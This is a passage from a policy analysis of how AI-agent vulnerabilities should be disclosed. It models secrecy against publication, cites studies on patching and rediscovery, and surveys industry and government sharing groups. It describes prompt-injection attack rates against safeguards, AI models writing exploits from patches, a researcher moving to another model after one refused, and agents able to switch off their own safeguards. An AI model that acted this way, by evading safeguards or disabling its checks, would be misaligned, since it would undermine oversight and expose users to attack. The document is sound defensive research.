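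| What the first vendor does | r | T in months | Expected number compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet, and the others take a year to find and fix the flaw | 0.05 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Publishes, and the others fix the flaw in about a week | 2 | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| Publishes, but attackers use AI to act ten times as fast | 20 | 0.25 | 9.9 |
| Warns the ten privately, with no leak | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Warns the ten privately, with a 10% chance of an immediate leak | 0.05, or 2 after a leak | 1 | 1.3 |

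The result depends only on r multiplied by T, so publication is better than secrecy when it shortens the repair time by a larger factor than it raises the attack rate. Here publication makes repairs 48 times as fast (a quarter of a month instead of twelve) and attacks 40 times as frequent, so it is slightly better. If AI raises the attack rate after publication to 20, attacks are 400 times as frequent as under secrecy, and publication is much worse. To break even, the ten vendors would have to finish their repairs in less than a day.

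Faster attackers do not always make secrecy the better choice. If AI also made attackers ten times as good at finding unannounced flaws, r under secrecy would be 0.5 and nearly all ten products would fall with or without disclosure. The comparison changes only if AI speeds up the use of published flaws more than the discovery of unpublished ones, or if it helps attackers more than it helps the vendors repairing the flaws. There is good reason to expect r to rise somewhat after publication. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of real attacks, found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster.

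The private warning does best by a wide margin, even with a risk of leaks. Its expected loss of 1.3 products combines a 90% chance of losing about 0.5 with a 10% chance of losing 8.6. That is somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes the ten vendors would still take a month after a leak. The warning remains better than publication at r = 2 until the chance of a leak reaches about 42%.

The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the warning, ten recipients together have a chance of nearly 10%. With 55 recipients, the chance passes 42% and the private warning loses its advantage. A vendor must also know whom to warn, and it may have no list of the small firms that made the same mistake.

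The formula leaves out a good deal:

- Attacks may surge in the first days after publication and then fade, but r is constant here.
- Some users never install updates, so their danger continues after the vendors have finished.
- All ten products count equally, whether they have a hundred users or a hundred million.
- One attacker might hit every product at once. Secrecy would then mean a 45% chance of losing all ten, which is much worse for customers who hoped to switch to another product.
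- Publication can help people whom the formula doesn't count, such as a customer investigating an old leak or a developer whose agent doesn't exist yet.

The last omission biases the example towards secrecy, because a record of one flaw can prevent similar flaws for years. The records about agents that could switch off their own safeguards might do this.

### When no full fix exists

The formula also assumes that the danger ends once the other vendors fix their products, but a filter or a retrained model only lowers the attack rate. Suppose the first vendor publishes its attack and the other ten add a filter within a week, which cuts r from 2 to 0.2. If attacks continue at that lower rate for the rest of the year, about 9.4 of the ten products would be compromised by the end of it, compared with 4.5 under secrecy.

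Publication would help defenders more than attackers over the full year only if the filter stopped more than 99.5% of attacks. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.8 stopped about 98% of the browser attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If r fell by the same proportion, publication would still result in a net loss of about 5.8 products. Publishing an attack that works on many products is therefore much harder to justify when defenders can only reduce how often it succeeds.

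Michael Bargury, a security researcher, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. He argues that vendors can't fix prompt injection, so asking researchers to report each successful prompt privately gives users a false sense of security. The vendor blocks one prompt and calls the problem fixed, but another appears, often the same day. Users never see what an attacker could do with their agent, so they can't judge whether its abilities are worth the risk.

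Bargury would treat these prompts like malware. When security firms find a new virus, they publish its hash, a fingerprint that other firms can use to recognise the file, rather than privately reporting the virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. He still wants vendors to receive reports about mistakes in an agent's architecture, since a vendor may have made a risky choice without realising it.

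Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in persuading buyers that vendors' own fixes aren't enough. But Anthropic's narrow repair after Comment and Control supports his view.

Partial fixes still force attackers to make more attempts. Browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, so the average number of attempts needed rises from about three to about 200, if each attempt is independent. The extra attempts matter a lot when each one is slow or conspicuous, for example when the attacker must email one particular person and wait for that person's agent to read the message. They matter less to someone who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and is content with five successes. Private reports can also do more than get one prompt blocked, because OpenAI trains its agents on attacks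 that have worked.

Attack prompts are also harder to share safely than malware, which weakens the comparison between them. Defenders can share a malware file's hash, which identifies the file without giving anyone a copy. But changing one word of a prompt changes its hash, and other vendors need the text itself to test their agents, so sharing a prompt usefully means sharing a working attack.

In terms of the example, Bargury assumes that publication hardly changes r, because attackers already have plenty of prompts. He is probably right about an ordinary injection against one product, and buyers may learn something from seeing it. The assumption looks unsafe for an attack that works across several companies' models, as those in Gray Swan's benchmark did. His complaint about the word "fixed" holds in both cases, because a vendor could keep the prompt private and still tell customers that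 it has only made the attack rarer.

### Publishing a defence without the attack

Vendors can publish a defence without publishing the attack it stops, though they often treat the two as one secret. Microsoft did this when it advised against combining untrusted text, secrets and outside communication in one agent. Advice like this shortens T for other vendors and should raise r only slightly. If it cut T in the example to three months and doubled r to 0.1, about 2.6 products would be compromised, fewer than under either secrecy or publication of the attack.

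More specific advice is more useful to both defenders and attackers. If a vendor gives notice that its agent now refuses to upload files to addresses the user didn't supply, other vendors learn what to build, but attackers also get a hint about what to try on those vendors' products in the meantime. The vendor can reduce this problem by warning the most exposed companies first. Once those companies have adopted the rule, the notice is of little further use to attackers.

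An attacker who obtains a filter can also practise against it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this problem with Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. When Grover's developers discarded every article that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Someone with a copy of an agent's injection filter could likewise keep only the attacks it misses, without sending the vendor any suspicious messages. A second vendor would also benefit from the filter, but could get it under a private agreement.

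## What software records show about disclosure, patching and attacks

The worked example used invented attack rates and repair times, but researchers have measured both in some form for conventional software. They have also estimated how often two people independently find the same flaw, which matters because a vendor's silence protects users only while attackers don't know about it. Most of these studies predate capable AI models, and they can include only flaws that left some record.

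### How publication affects patching speed

The economist Ashish Arora, who helped write the embargo model, also tested its main assumption, that vendors patch a flaw faster once it is public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) took flaws from the records of the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a security website. They measured how long each flaw went without a patch, using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Once a flaw was public, its vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood stays constant over time, a patch that would take 100 days on average in private takes about 40 days after publication.

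However, the published flaws were not a random sample, which can distort the comparison. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalyses data shared by Arora and colleagues on 2,081 patches for flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than private ones. The blogger suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors patch those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concludes that patches for private flaws took about 35% longer than patches for public ones.

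The published model output seems to show the opposite. In this kind of model, a positive number means that patches arrived sooner. The output has positive numbers for severe flaws and open-source products, and Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched both faster. The average number for private reports is positive too, which means vendors were about 35% more likely to patch a private flaw at any given moment. By the blogger's simplified formula, however, vendors patched private flaws faster in 2001 and 2002 but slower in 2003. The model also fits the data poorly, so it neither confirms nor overturns the 2010 estimate.

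How fast vendors patch a flaw also depends on the kind of harm it can do. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, used survival analysis on records from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's computer emergency team and vendors' websites. They found that vendors patched flaws that threatened the confidentiality of data (such as a flaw that could leak a client list) or its integrity faster than flaws that threatened only its availability.

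When several vendors share a flaw, the first vendor to patch can leave the others' customers exposed. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws that affected products from several CNAs. Vendors released fixes a median of four days after disclosure, but the median gap between the first patch and the last ranged from 35 days to more than a year. The worked example assumes that ten vendors could finish their repairs within a week of publication, which therefore looks optimistic.

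Users add a further delay. *The Attack of the Clones* covers 8.4 million Windows computers and 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs. Typically, no more than 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch when an exploit came out. Some computers had several copies of the same faulty code, and an owner who updated one copy could wrongly believe the problem was gone.

### How often two people find the same flaw

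In 2017 two research groups published very different estimates of rediscovery. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private group's secret collection of 207 flaws and their exploits, which spanned 2002 to 2016. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose 5.7% of such flaws within a year, and that a flaw lasts 6.9 years on average before it becomes public. According to CyberScoop, their rediscovery estimates were 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

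Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used vendors' bug records instead, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if the records showed a duplicate report. In their first version, they estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year. *Something is very wrong with Belfer bug* (2017), a blog post, objected that they had counted every merged entry in Chrome's bug tracker as a rediscovery. Engineers can merge two entries even if no second person found the flaw, for instance because one repair covers both. The estimates changed twice that year. The middle row of the table comes from *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, slides that Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017) presented at Black Hat.

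| Version | Rediscovery in Chrome | Rediscovery in all products studied |
|---|---|---|
| Original report, July 2017 | 468 of 3,397 flaws (13.8%) | 15% to 20% within a year |
| Black Hat slides, summer 2017 | 108 of 1,739 flaws (6.2%) | 268 of 2,649 flaws (10.1%) |
| Revised report, October 2017 | 10.8% | 12.7% |

The rate for Chrome more than halved and then rose again, so it depends heavily on how researchers count duplicates. The rate also differed between products. In the Black Hat slides, it was 2.4% for the encryption library OpenSSL and 21.9% for Android.

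Even the revised estimate is more than twice RAND's, mainly because the two groups studied different flaws. RAND's flaws came from professionals who wanted exploits that would keep working. RAND counted a second finder only if the flaw became public, so it would have missed a spy agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues studied reported flaws in a few heavily searched products, where many bounty hunters examine the same new code with similar tools.

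The estimated rediscovery rates differ most over the length of a typical embargo. In their revised report, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first disclosure. Someone else therefore found at least 6% of the Chrome flaws and 13% of the Android flaws within a month, compared with less than 1% of the flaws RAND studied within 90 days.

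Both estimates are lower than the worked example's assumption that attackers had a 45% chance of finding an unannounced flaw within a year. Over a year of secrecy, about 0.6 of the ten products would be lost at RAND's rate and about 2.2 at the Android rate, compared with 3.9 under publication. So the break-even condition favoured secrecy before AI, at least if attackers found flaws no more often than the people in these records.

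Rediscovery is also useful to defenders. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses rediscovery to estimate how hard it is to find flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. The study concludes that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find any, presumably because the easy ones are found first.

Evidence on whether AI has raised the rate is still mostly anecdotal. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how someone who sorts incoming reports sees nearly identical ones arrive within days after one person finds a flaw with an AI tool. Anand, the researcher who collected this account, asks how many other people find the same flaw and do not report it.

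Some open-source maintainers now propose dropping embargoes for flaws found by AI models, on the assumption that anyone else could find them too. Stanley (2026) objected on a security mailing list that public AI services are slow and expensive. In his view, saying that someone else could find the flaw with the same model amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. He still advises colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about using shared AI services to draft advisories for flaws that are still secret.

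A simple calculation suggests that AI should raise the rate at which separate teams find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and two teams each find 100 of them at random. On average, the second team will find 10% of the first team's flaws. If AI lets each team find 500, the overlap rises to 50%. Teams that use the same model probably overlap even more, because they don't search at random. But software may contain so many flaws that even large searches overlap very little. Risky Business' *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that Anthropic and its partners found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects in six weeks.

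### From a patch to a working attack

In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues showed that software could automatically turn a patch into an attack. Many patches add a missing check, such as a limit on the length of a file name. Their system compared the old and new versions of a program, located the new check and calculated an input that would fail it. The old version lacked the check, so the same input exploited the flaw. The system worked on patches for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes. Brumley and colleagues did not expect it to work for every patch, but they warned that the first people to receive a staggered update could attack those still waiting.

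In practice, attackers continued to need scarce experts for years. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released its patch.

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, then measured how quickly AI models can do the same work. They gave several Claude models real patches and a computer without internet access. Each model had to write an input that crashed the unpatched program but not the patched one, then turn that crash into an exploit that gave it control. The table shows results for Mythos Preview, the strongest model they tested.

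| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Information about each fix | Changes to the source code, the component's name and a severity rating | Old and new compiled files, and Microsoft's advisory |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14, in about three hours | 18, in under six hours |
| Working exploits | 8, in about 12 hours | 8, for $15,700 in total |
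| Time defenders had | A median of 19 days between the public code change and the release | About seven days for a managed update service to offer a patch to 90% of machines |

With its safeguards switched off, the less capable, publicly available Opus 4.8 produced two Firefox exploits and no Windows ones. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 Windows flaws that Microsoft had rated as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Administrators who use those ratings to decide which patches can wait may need to reconsider.

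These were only partial attacks. Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences. Only someone who can already run programs on the machine can use the Windows flaws. But writing the exploit used to be the slowest step, and a Windows exploit now costs about $2,000.

The Firefox test also shows that withholding an advisory does little to protect users. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits without seeing the advisory text or the original bug report. However, Xiao and colleagues gave it only patches that they knew fixed security flaws. An attacker would first have to find a silent fix among all the other changes.

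Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 Firefox flaws in all 50 of its attempts. This suggests that attackers who separately give the same model the same patch will often get the same result. It doesn't measure rediscovery, because the model had the patches to work from.

### Why open code gives a silent fix away

In May 2026 Linux developers tried to keep a security flaw secret while publishing its fix. They told a closed list of security engineers about the flaw and released the code change without mentioning it. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes how this failed. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, posted a link to the change without comment, which his readers took as a sign that it fixed a vulnerability. A researcher called _SiCk worked out the flaw from the code and published it as "Copy Fail 2", which briefly confused defenders because others knew it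 as Dirty Frag.

Spengler, an expert, regularly watches for such changes, but software can now do some of this work. Willison (2026) relays an account from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Madhavapeddy shared a fix for discussion, expecting a week or two before the release. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that tried to reach files outside its public folder by disguising characters in the file path. He concluded that automated programs were monitoring public code. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* (2026), the notice for the finished release, urges users to upgrade as soon as possible.

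The ten-minute figure deserves some caution because automated scanners try this trick on websites all the time, and the account doesn't compare the requests with ordinary traffic. Madhavapeddy's test is stronger evidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his agents found the exploit when he gave them only a rough idea of the flaw. According to Willison, Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

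If a rough description is enough, even a deliberately vague advisory can help attackers. But withholding the advisory wouldn't have helped much here, because the code change was already public and more detailed than a description would be.

Defenders can read public fixes too. In spring 2026 a team reported a flaw to two web server projects, nginx and Apache, and each published a fix within a day. The team then used AI to study the fixes and found the same flaw in Microsoft's IIS and two other products. The makers of those three products could learn of the flaw only because the first two fixes were public, although an attacker could have found it the same way.

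When a vendor makes a fix on its own servers, outsiders have no files to compare. An attacker who already has a working injection may notice when it stops working, and can try variations to infer what changed. The AI speeds that Xiao and colleagues measured apply to a harness that users install, especially one with public code, such as the library behind Claude Code's sandbox, but not to a retrained model or an updated server-side filter.

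### Secret designs and the TETRA radio ciphers

Secrecy can also preserve a weakness by hiding the design from people who would have found it. TETRA, a radio standard from the 1990s, is a well-known example. Police forces, emergency services, armies and power companies use it around the world. ETSI, the European standards body responsible for TETRA, kept the standard's encryption algorithms secret from everyone except organisations that signed a confidentiality agreement.

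Researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, extracted the algorithms from a Motorola radio and announced their findings in July 2023. One algorithm, TEA1, accepted an 80-bit key but reduced it to 32 bits before encrypting. This cut the number of possible keys from about 10²⁴, far too many for an attacker to try, to about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer could try in about a minute. Anyone who did so could listen to the radio traffic.

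Some people in the industry evidently knew that the encryption was weak. In a leaked US diplomatic cable from 2006, an equipment seller described the exported version as using less than 40 bits. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and said export rules had determined the algorithm's strength. The secrecy therefore harmed customers most, because they could not check what they were buying.

Midnight Blue waited about a year and a half after first reporting the flaws before publishing them. Manufacturers could fix some of the others with software updates, but no patch could lengthen TEA1's effective key. TEA1 users had to switch to another algorithm or add a second layer of encryption. ETSI later decided to make the algorithms public.

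TETRA often appears in lists of secret designs that failed, alongside the ciphers for DVDs, transit cards and car keys. Such lists can't show how often secrecy leads to failure, because a design appears only if outsiders obtain it, break it and publish the result. They leave out secret designs that held up or that only criminals broke. ETSI had also kept TEA2, TETRA's algorithm for European emergency services, secret, but Midnight Blue found no comparable shortcut in it.

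Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it, either. Anthropic and its partners found thousands of suspected flaws in open-source code that anyone could have read. Still, secrecy hid a basic weakness in TETRA for more than two decades, even though police forces depend on it. An AI vendor's secret filter gets more outside testing than TEA1 did, because any customer can try attacks on it.

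### The strain on the CVE system

AI has made flaws easier to find, and the public system for recording them is struggling to keep up. Epoch AI, a research group, counted CVE records from 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. Limiting the count to these organisations excluded poor-quality reports from other sources. In June 2026, the organisations published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as in the busiest month before April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise, but that greater interest in looking for flaws may also have contributed.

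Small projects are under pressure too. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote in August that it had received about 20 private security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About three-quarters contained something worth investigating, so he could not ignore them. GitHub used to assign CVE numbers to his advisories in two or three days but now took three or four weeks. He had started releasing fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in place of the number.

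The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records, in a form that security scanners can read. In 2026 it began annotating a smaller share of records and giving priority to those its operators considered most important. A flaw in a small company's agent could easily go unannotated, and a scanner that relies on the database might then fail to flag it.

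These delays make publication less useful to defenders than the older studies suggest. An attacker's AI can read rclone's code change as soon as it appears, but a company that waits for a CVE number may not learn of the flaw for weeks. Careful administrators follow a project's own announcements, but a typical business uses too many programs to do this for all of them by hand.

### How far these findings apply to AI agents

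The harness is ordinary software, so most of these findings apply to it directly. Users of an old harness are in much the same position as owners of unpatched Windows programs. Arora's result suggests that a vendor will fix a harness flaw sooner if researchers are free to publish it.

Rediscovery may be more common for prompt injection than for ordinary flaws, because the same attack can work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues report that AI researchers repeatedly asked them where to report flaws involving more than one developer. The rate of rediscovery would be hard to measure, though, because it is unclear whether two researchers who fool the same agent with differently worded emails have found one flaw or two. Herr and colleagues had a similar problem with merged entries, even though they had definite pieces of faulty code to compare.

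The findings about patching speed depend heavily on the patches being complete. In Arora's data, a flaw counted as fixed once the vendor released a patch, so a partial repair like Anthropic's after Comment and Control would have counted as complete.

The figures on patch installation don't apply when the vendor retrains a model, because no users are left on the old one. But the same injection may still work on the new model some of the time. Researchers studying agent fixes would have to measure that remaining attack success rate over time, and they could learn very little about it from the date of the fix.

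## How well closed sharing groups spread defensive knowledge

In the worked example, a vendor that privately warned ten others protected far more of their products than it would have by publishing or keeping quiet. That result assumed the vendor would send the warning, it would reach the right companies, and few of them would leak it. Security firms have run closed groups for decades, and researchers and auditors have measured how well some of them work. Much less is public about the groups AI companies have formed.

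### Phishing sites that one company knew about and another did not

Banks hire take-down companies to get fake banking websites removed. In the 2000s each of these companies worked from its own list of suspect sites. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The consequence of non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, compared six months of lists from several sources, including two take-down companies. The company responsible for removing a site often learned of it late or not at all, even though the site was on somebody else's list.

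According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, a take-down company can typically remove a page within 24 hours of learning about it, but two such companies didn't know about more than a third of the pages that imitated their own clients. CircleID (2008) reported that sites stayed up about five days longer when the hired company didn't know about them, and about two days longer when it learned of them late. In a blog post quoted by Shostack + Friends Blog (2008), Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk.

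The delay is better established than the dollar figure, which came from what Clayton called a "rough and ready" model. Even so, differences between the sites may explain part of the delay. A site that a specialist company fails to notice may also be harder to remove, or may attract fewer victims.

In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore suggested that the companies exchange their raw lists of phishing sites so that each could find the sites imitating its own clients, but they declined. Threatpost later quoted the researchers' complaint that the companies were still refusing, despite proposals meant to address their worries about competition.

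A long list of fake sites helped a company win business, and sharing it would have helped rivals that had spent less on compiling theirs, much as the free-riding models predict. Fear of helping attackers can't explain the refusal to share, because a criminal who sets up a fake site already knows its address. AI vendors may have similar commercial reasons for not warning each other, even when they cite security.

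Some information about agent attacks is as safe to share as a phishing address. If a supplier's web page carries hidden instructions telling agents to steal files, other vendors can block the page and the address that receives the files, and the attacker learns only that someone has noticed. Sharing the wording of the instructions is riskier because anyone who obtains it has a working attack.

### What members get from sharing programmes

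Companies now sell lists like these as threat intelligence feeds. In *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared the feeds of two leading commercial vendors. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the feeds shared only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor had it about a month before the other on average. Li, Dunn and colleagues had also found little overlap among dozens of public and commercial feeds in *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019).

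The two vendors' indicators overlap by only a few percent, so a customer of one misses nearly everything the other knows, and pooling the feeds would add a lot. If the vendors found indicators at random, that overlap would mean that each saw only a few percent of what the attackers used. Each may see more than that, because the vendors have different customers in different places.

Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals and found that customers tended to prefer a small number of well-checked indicators to a bigger feed, because their analysts had little time. An AI vendor that receives thousands of jailbreak prompts from a rival would face the same problem, because it would have to work out which ones succeed against its own model before it could learn anything from them.

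The US government has run a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) operates the service, which automatically passes threat indicators between companies and federal agencies. *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, a September 2024 audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. An important cause was that one federal agency had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns. The auditors also criticised CISA for having no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

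Legal protection and free membership were evidently not enough to sustain sharing in this programme. The programme also depended heavily on one contributor, which would be a danger in any small group of AI companies. We can't tell from the fall in indicators how much protection anyone lost, because the auditors didn't count the attacks those indicators stopped.

### When a member leaks

Microsoft has long run a programme that gives selected security companies advance details of flaws in its products, so that they can prepare defences before attackers study the patch. In 2012 attack code for a Windows flaw leaked, and Microsoft expelled a Chinese firewall maker, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching its confidentiality agreement. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft suspected Chinese partners in the programme of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email server before a mass hacking campaign.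 In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether another leak had helped attackers exploit its SharePoint software. Microsoft did not publicly confirm a leak, but it stopped giving some Chinese companies sample attack code and offered them written descriptions instead.

Sharing within trusted groups sometimes helps attackers. The programme has had at least three known or suspected leaks since 2012, which is fairly few given its dozens of members, although a spy agency that used leaked details carefully might never be noticed. Microsoft's response suggests a sensible compromise for AI vendors, who could tell a wide group how to block an attack and give the working prompt only to the few companies that need it for testing.

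A warning is less likely to leak from a smaller group. In the worked example, each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, so sharing it with five companies gives about a 5% chance of a leak. But most makers of agents would not receive the warning.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the members taking part as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary and covers three categories:

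- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and poisoned training data
- threats, such as the people who may be trying to manipulate a model and the methods they use
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to test their own models, generate training data to close a known gap, or repair their own systems. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property, and comply with antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors.

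It is unclear how many agent flaws fit these categories. A prompt injection is an adversarial input, so a new injection technique would seem to qualify. It is less clear that a mistake in the harness, such as the upload that skipped approval, qualifies, because the agreement defines flaws by their effect on "frontier AI models". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* described the scope as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety, and a leak of one firm's client list probably poses neither kind of risk.

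The Frontier Model Forum first reported on the results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had shared information in the covered categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

The Forum's members therefore do share flaws, unlike the take-down companies. But outsiders can't tell how many flaws members exchanged, whether every member contributed, or how long a flaw's discoverer waited before telling the others. The Forum also gave no example of a member repairing a product because of a warning. It could, without helping attackers, publish the number of flaws shared, the typical delay before sharing, and the proportion that led to a repair.

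Some publicly disclosed agent flaws offer a partial check on how well the Forum spreads defensive knowledge. The agreement covered both Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub when researchers found that each had left secrets in a parent process. It is unclear whether GitHub shared the problem through the Forum, but membership did not keep the secrets out of either agent's reach. Anthropic, Google and GitHub have also not said publicly whether Anthropic told the other two about Guan's first report of Comment and Control.

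Most companies that build agents don't belong to the Forum. Nonmembers include Cursor and Cline, which make coding agents, as well as DeepSeek and every small project with a flaw in the CVE list. They still benefit if they build on a model that a member has trained to resist an attack shared through the Forum. A member's fix to its own harness doesn't help them, because it stays in that member's product. The Forum plans to try sharing with other companies, starting with other developers of the most advanced models, so small harness makers are unlikely to be next.

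### The American plans for a wider group

The US government has wanted a larger group since 2025, when President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). ISACs normally serve one sector, such as banking, and this would be the first to serve a technology. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that an implementation memo was still a draft and the centre had no timeline. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan at that point as an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

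Some existing groups doubt that a new centre is necessary. IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, argues that the government could make better use of groups that already share information about AI-driven threats. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, similarly told Congress in June to strengthen existing channels because building on trusted relationships is faster than starting again (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Both organisations run channels that a new centre might replace, so they aren't neutral, but the collapse of the federal indicator service suggests that their concern about trust is justified. Their argument is weaker for small agent builders, since few belong to either group.

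A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a separate, voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws. It is meant to coordinate who searches which software, check what they find and help distribute patches. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that one aim was to keep AI developers and operators of essential services from duplicating each other's work.

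Gold Eagle could save a lot of effort if several companies are using similar models to look for flaws in the same programs. However, the order covers software flaws generally, and the public descriptions don't mention prompt injection. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Protecting that data matters because a central collection of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first.

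The White House AI task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, may eventually set rules for what AI companies must report, but it has not adopted any. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on the government's handling of AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. At a meeting on 12 November, members discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, adds that they also considered how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

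CISA already exchanges information with critical infrastructure operators, but it has been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the task force could struggle to work with those operators without CISA.

### The law that protects companies that share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 supports much of this activity by allowing companies to exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government, and by protecting them from some lawsuits for doing so. Its definition of an indicator includes a security vulnerability and a method of exploiting one, so the bookkeeper's vendor could probably rely on the Act when describing the upload flaw to a rival. A description of the repair would probably count as a defensive measure.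 It is less clear whether the Act covers a jailbreak that makes a model give dangerous advice without threatening any computer system.

The cyber threat-sharing law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Congress has kept it going with short extensions, including one that FDD (2026) dates to 30 January. Banks, utilities and other industries want its protection to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A longer renewal has stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

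If the law lapses, companies may still share information, but their lawyers will have more reason to object. A warning about an agent flaw is most useful in the first few days, so even a short legal review could make it much less useful. CNAS (2026), a Washington research group, noted in March that the administration's AI plans rely heavily on the voluntary cooperation this law makes possible.

The government has also replaced the council through which agencies and infrastructure operators discussed threats, and Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new council's charter omits the old one's liability protections. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what AI companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information the companies give the government. Evidently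 the Forum's agreement has not settled every legal question for its members.

### Why reports to European authorities may go no further

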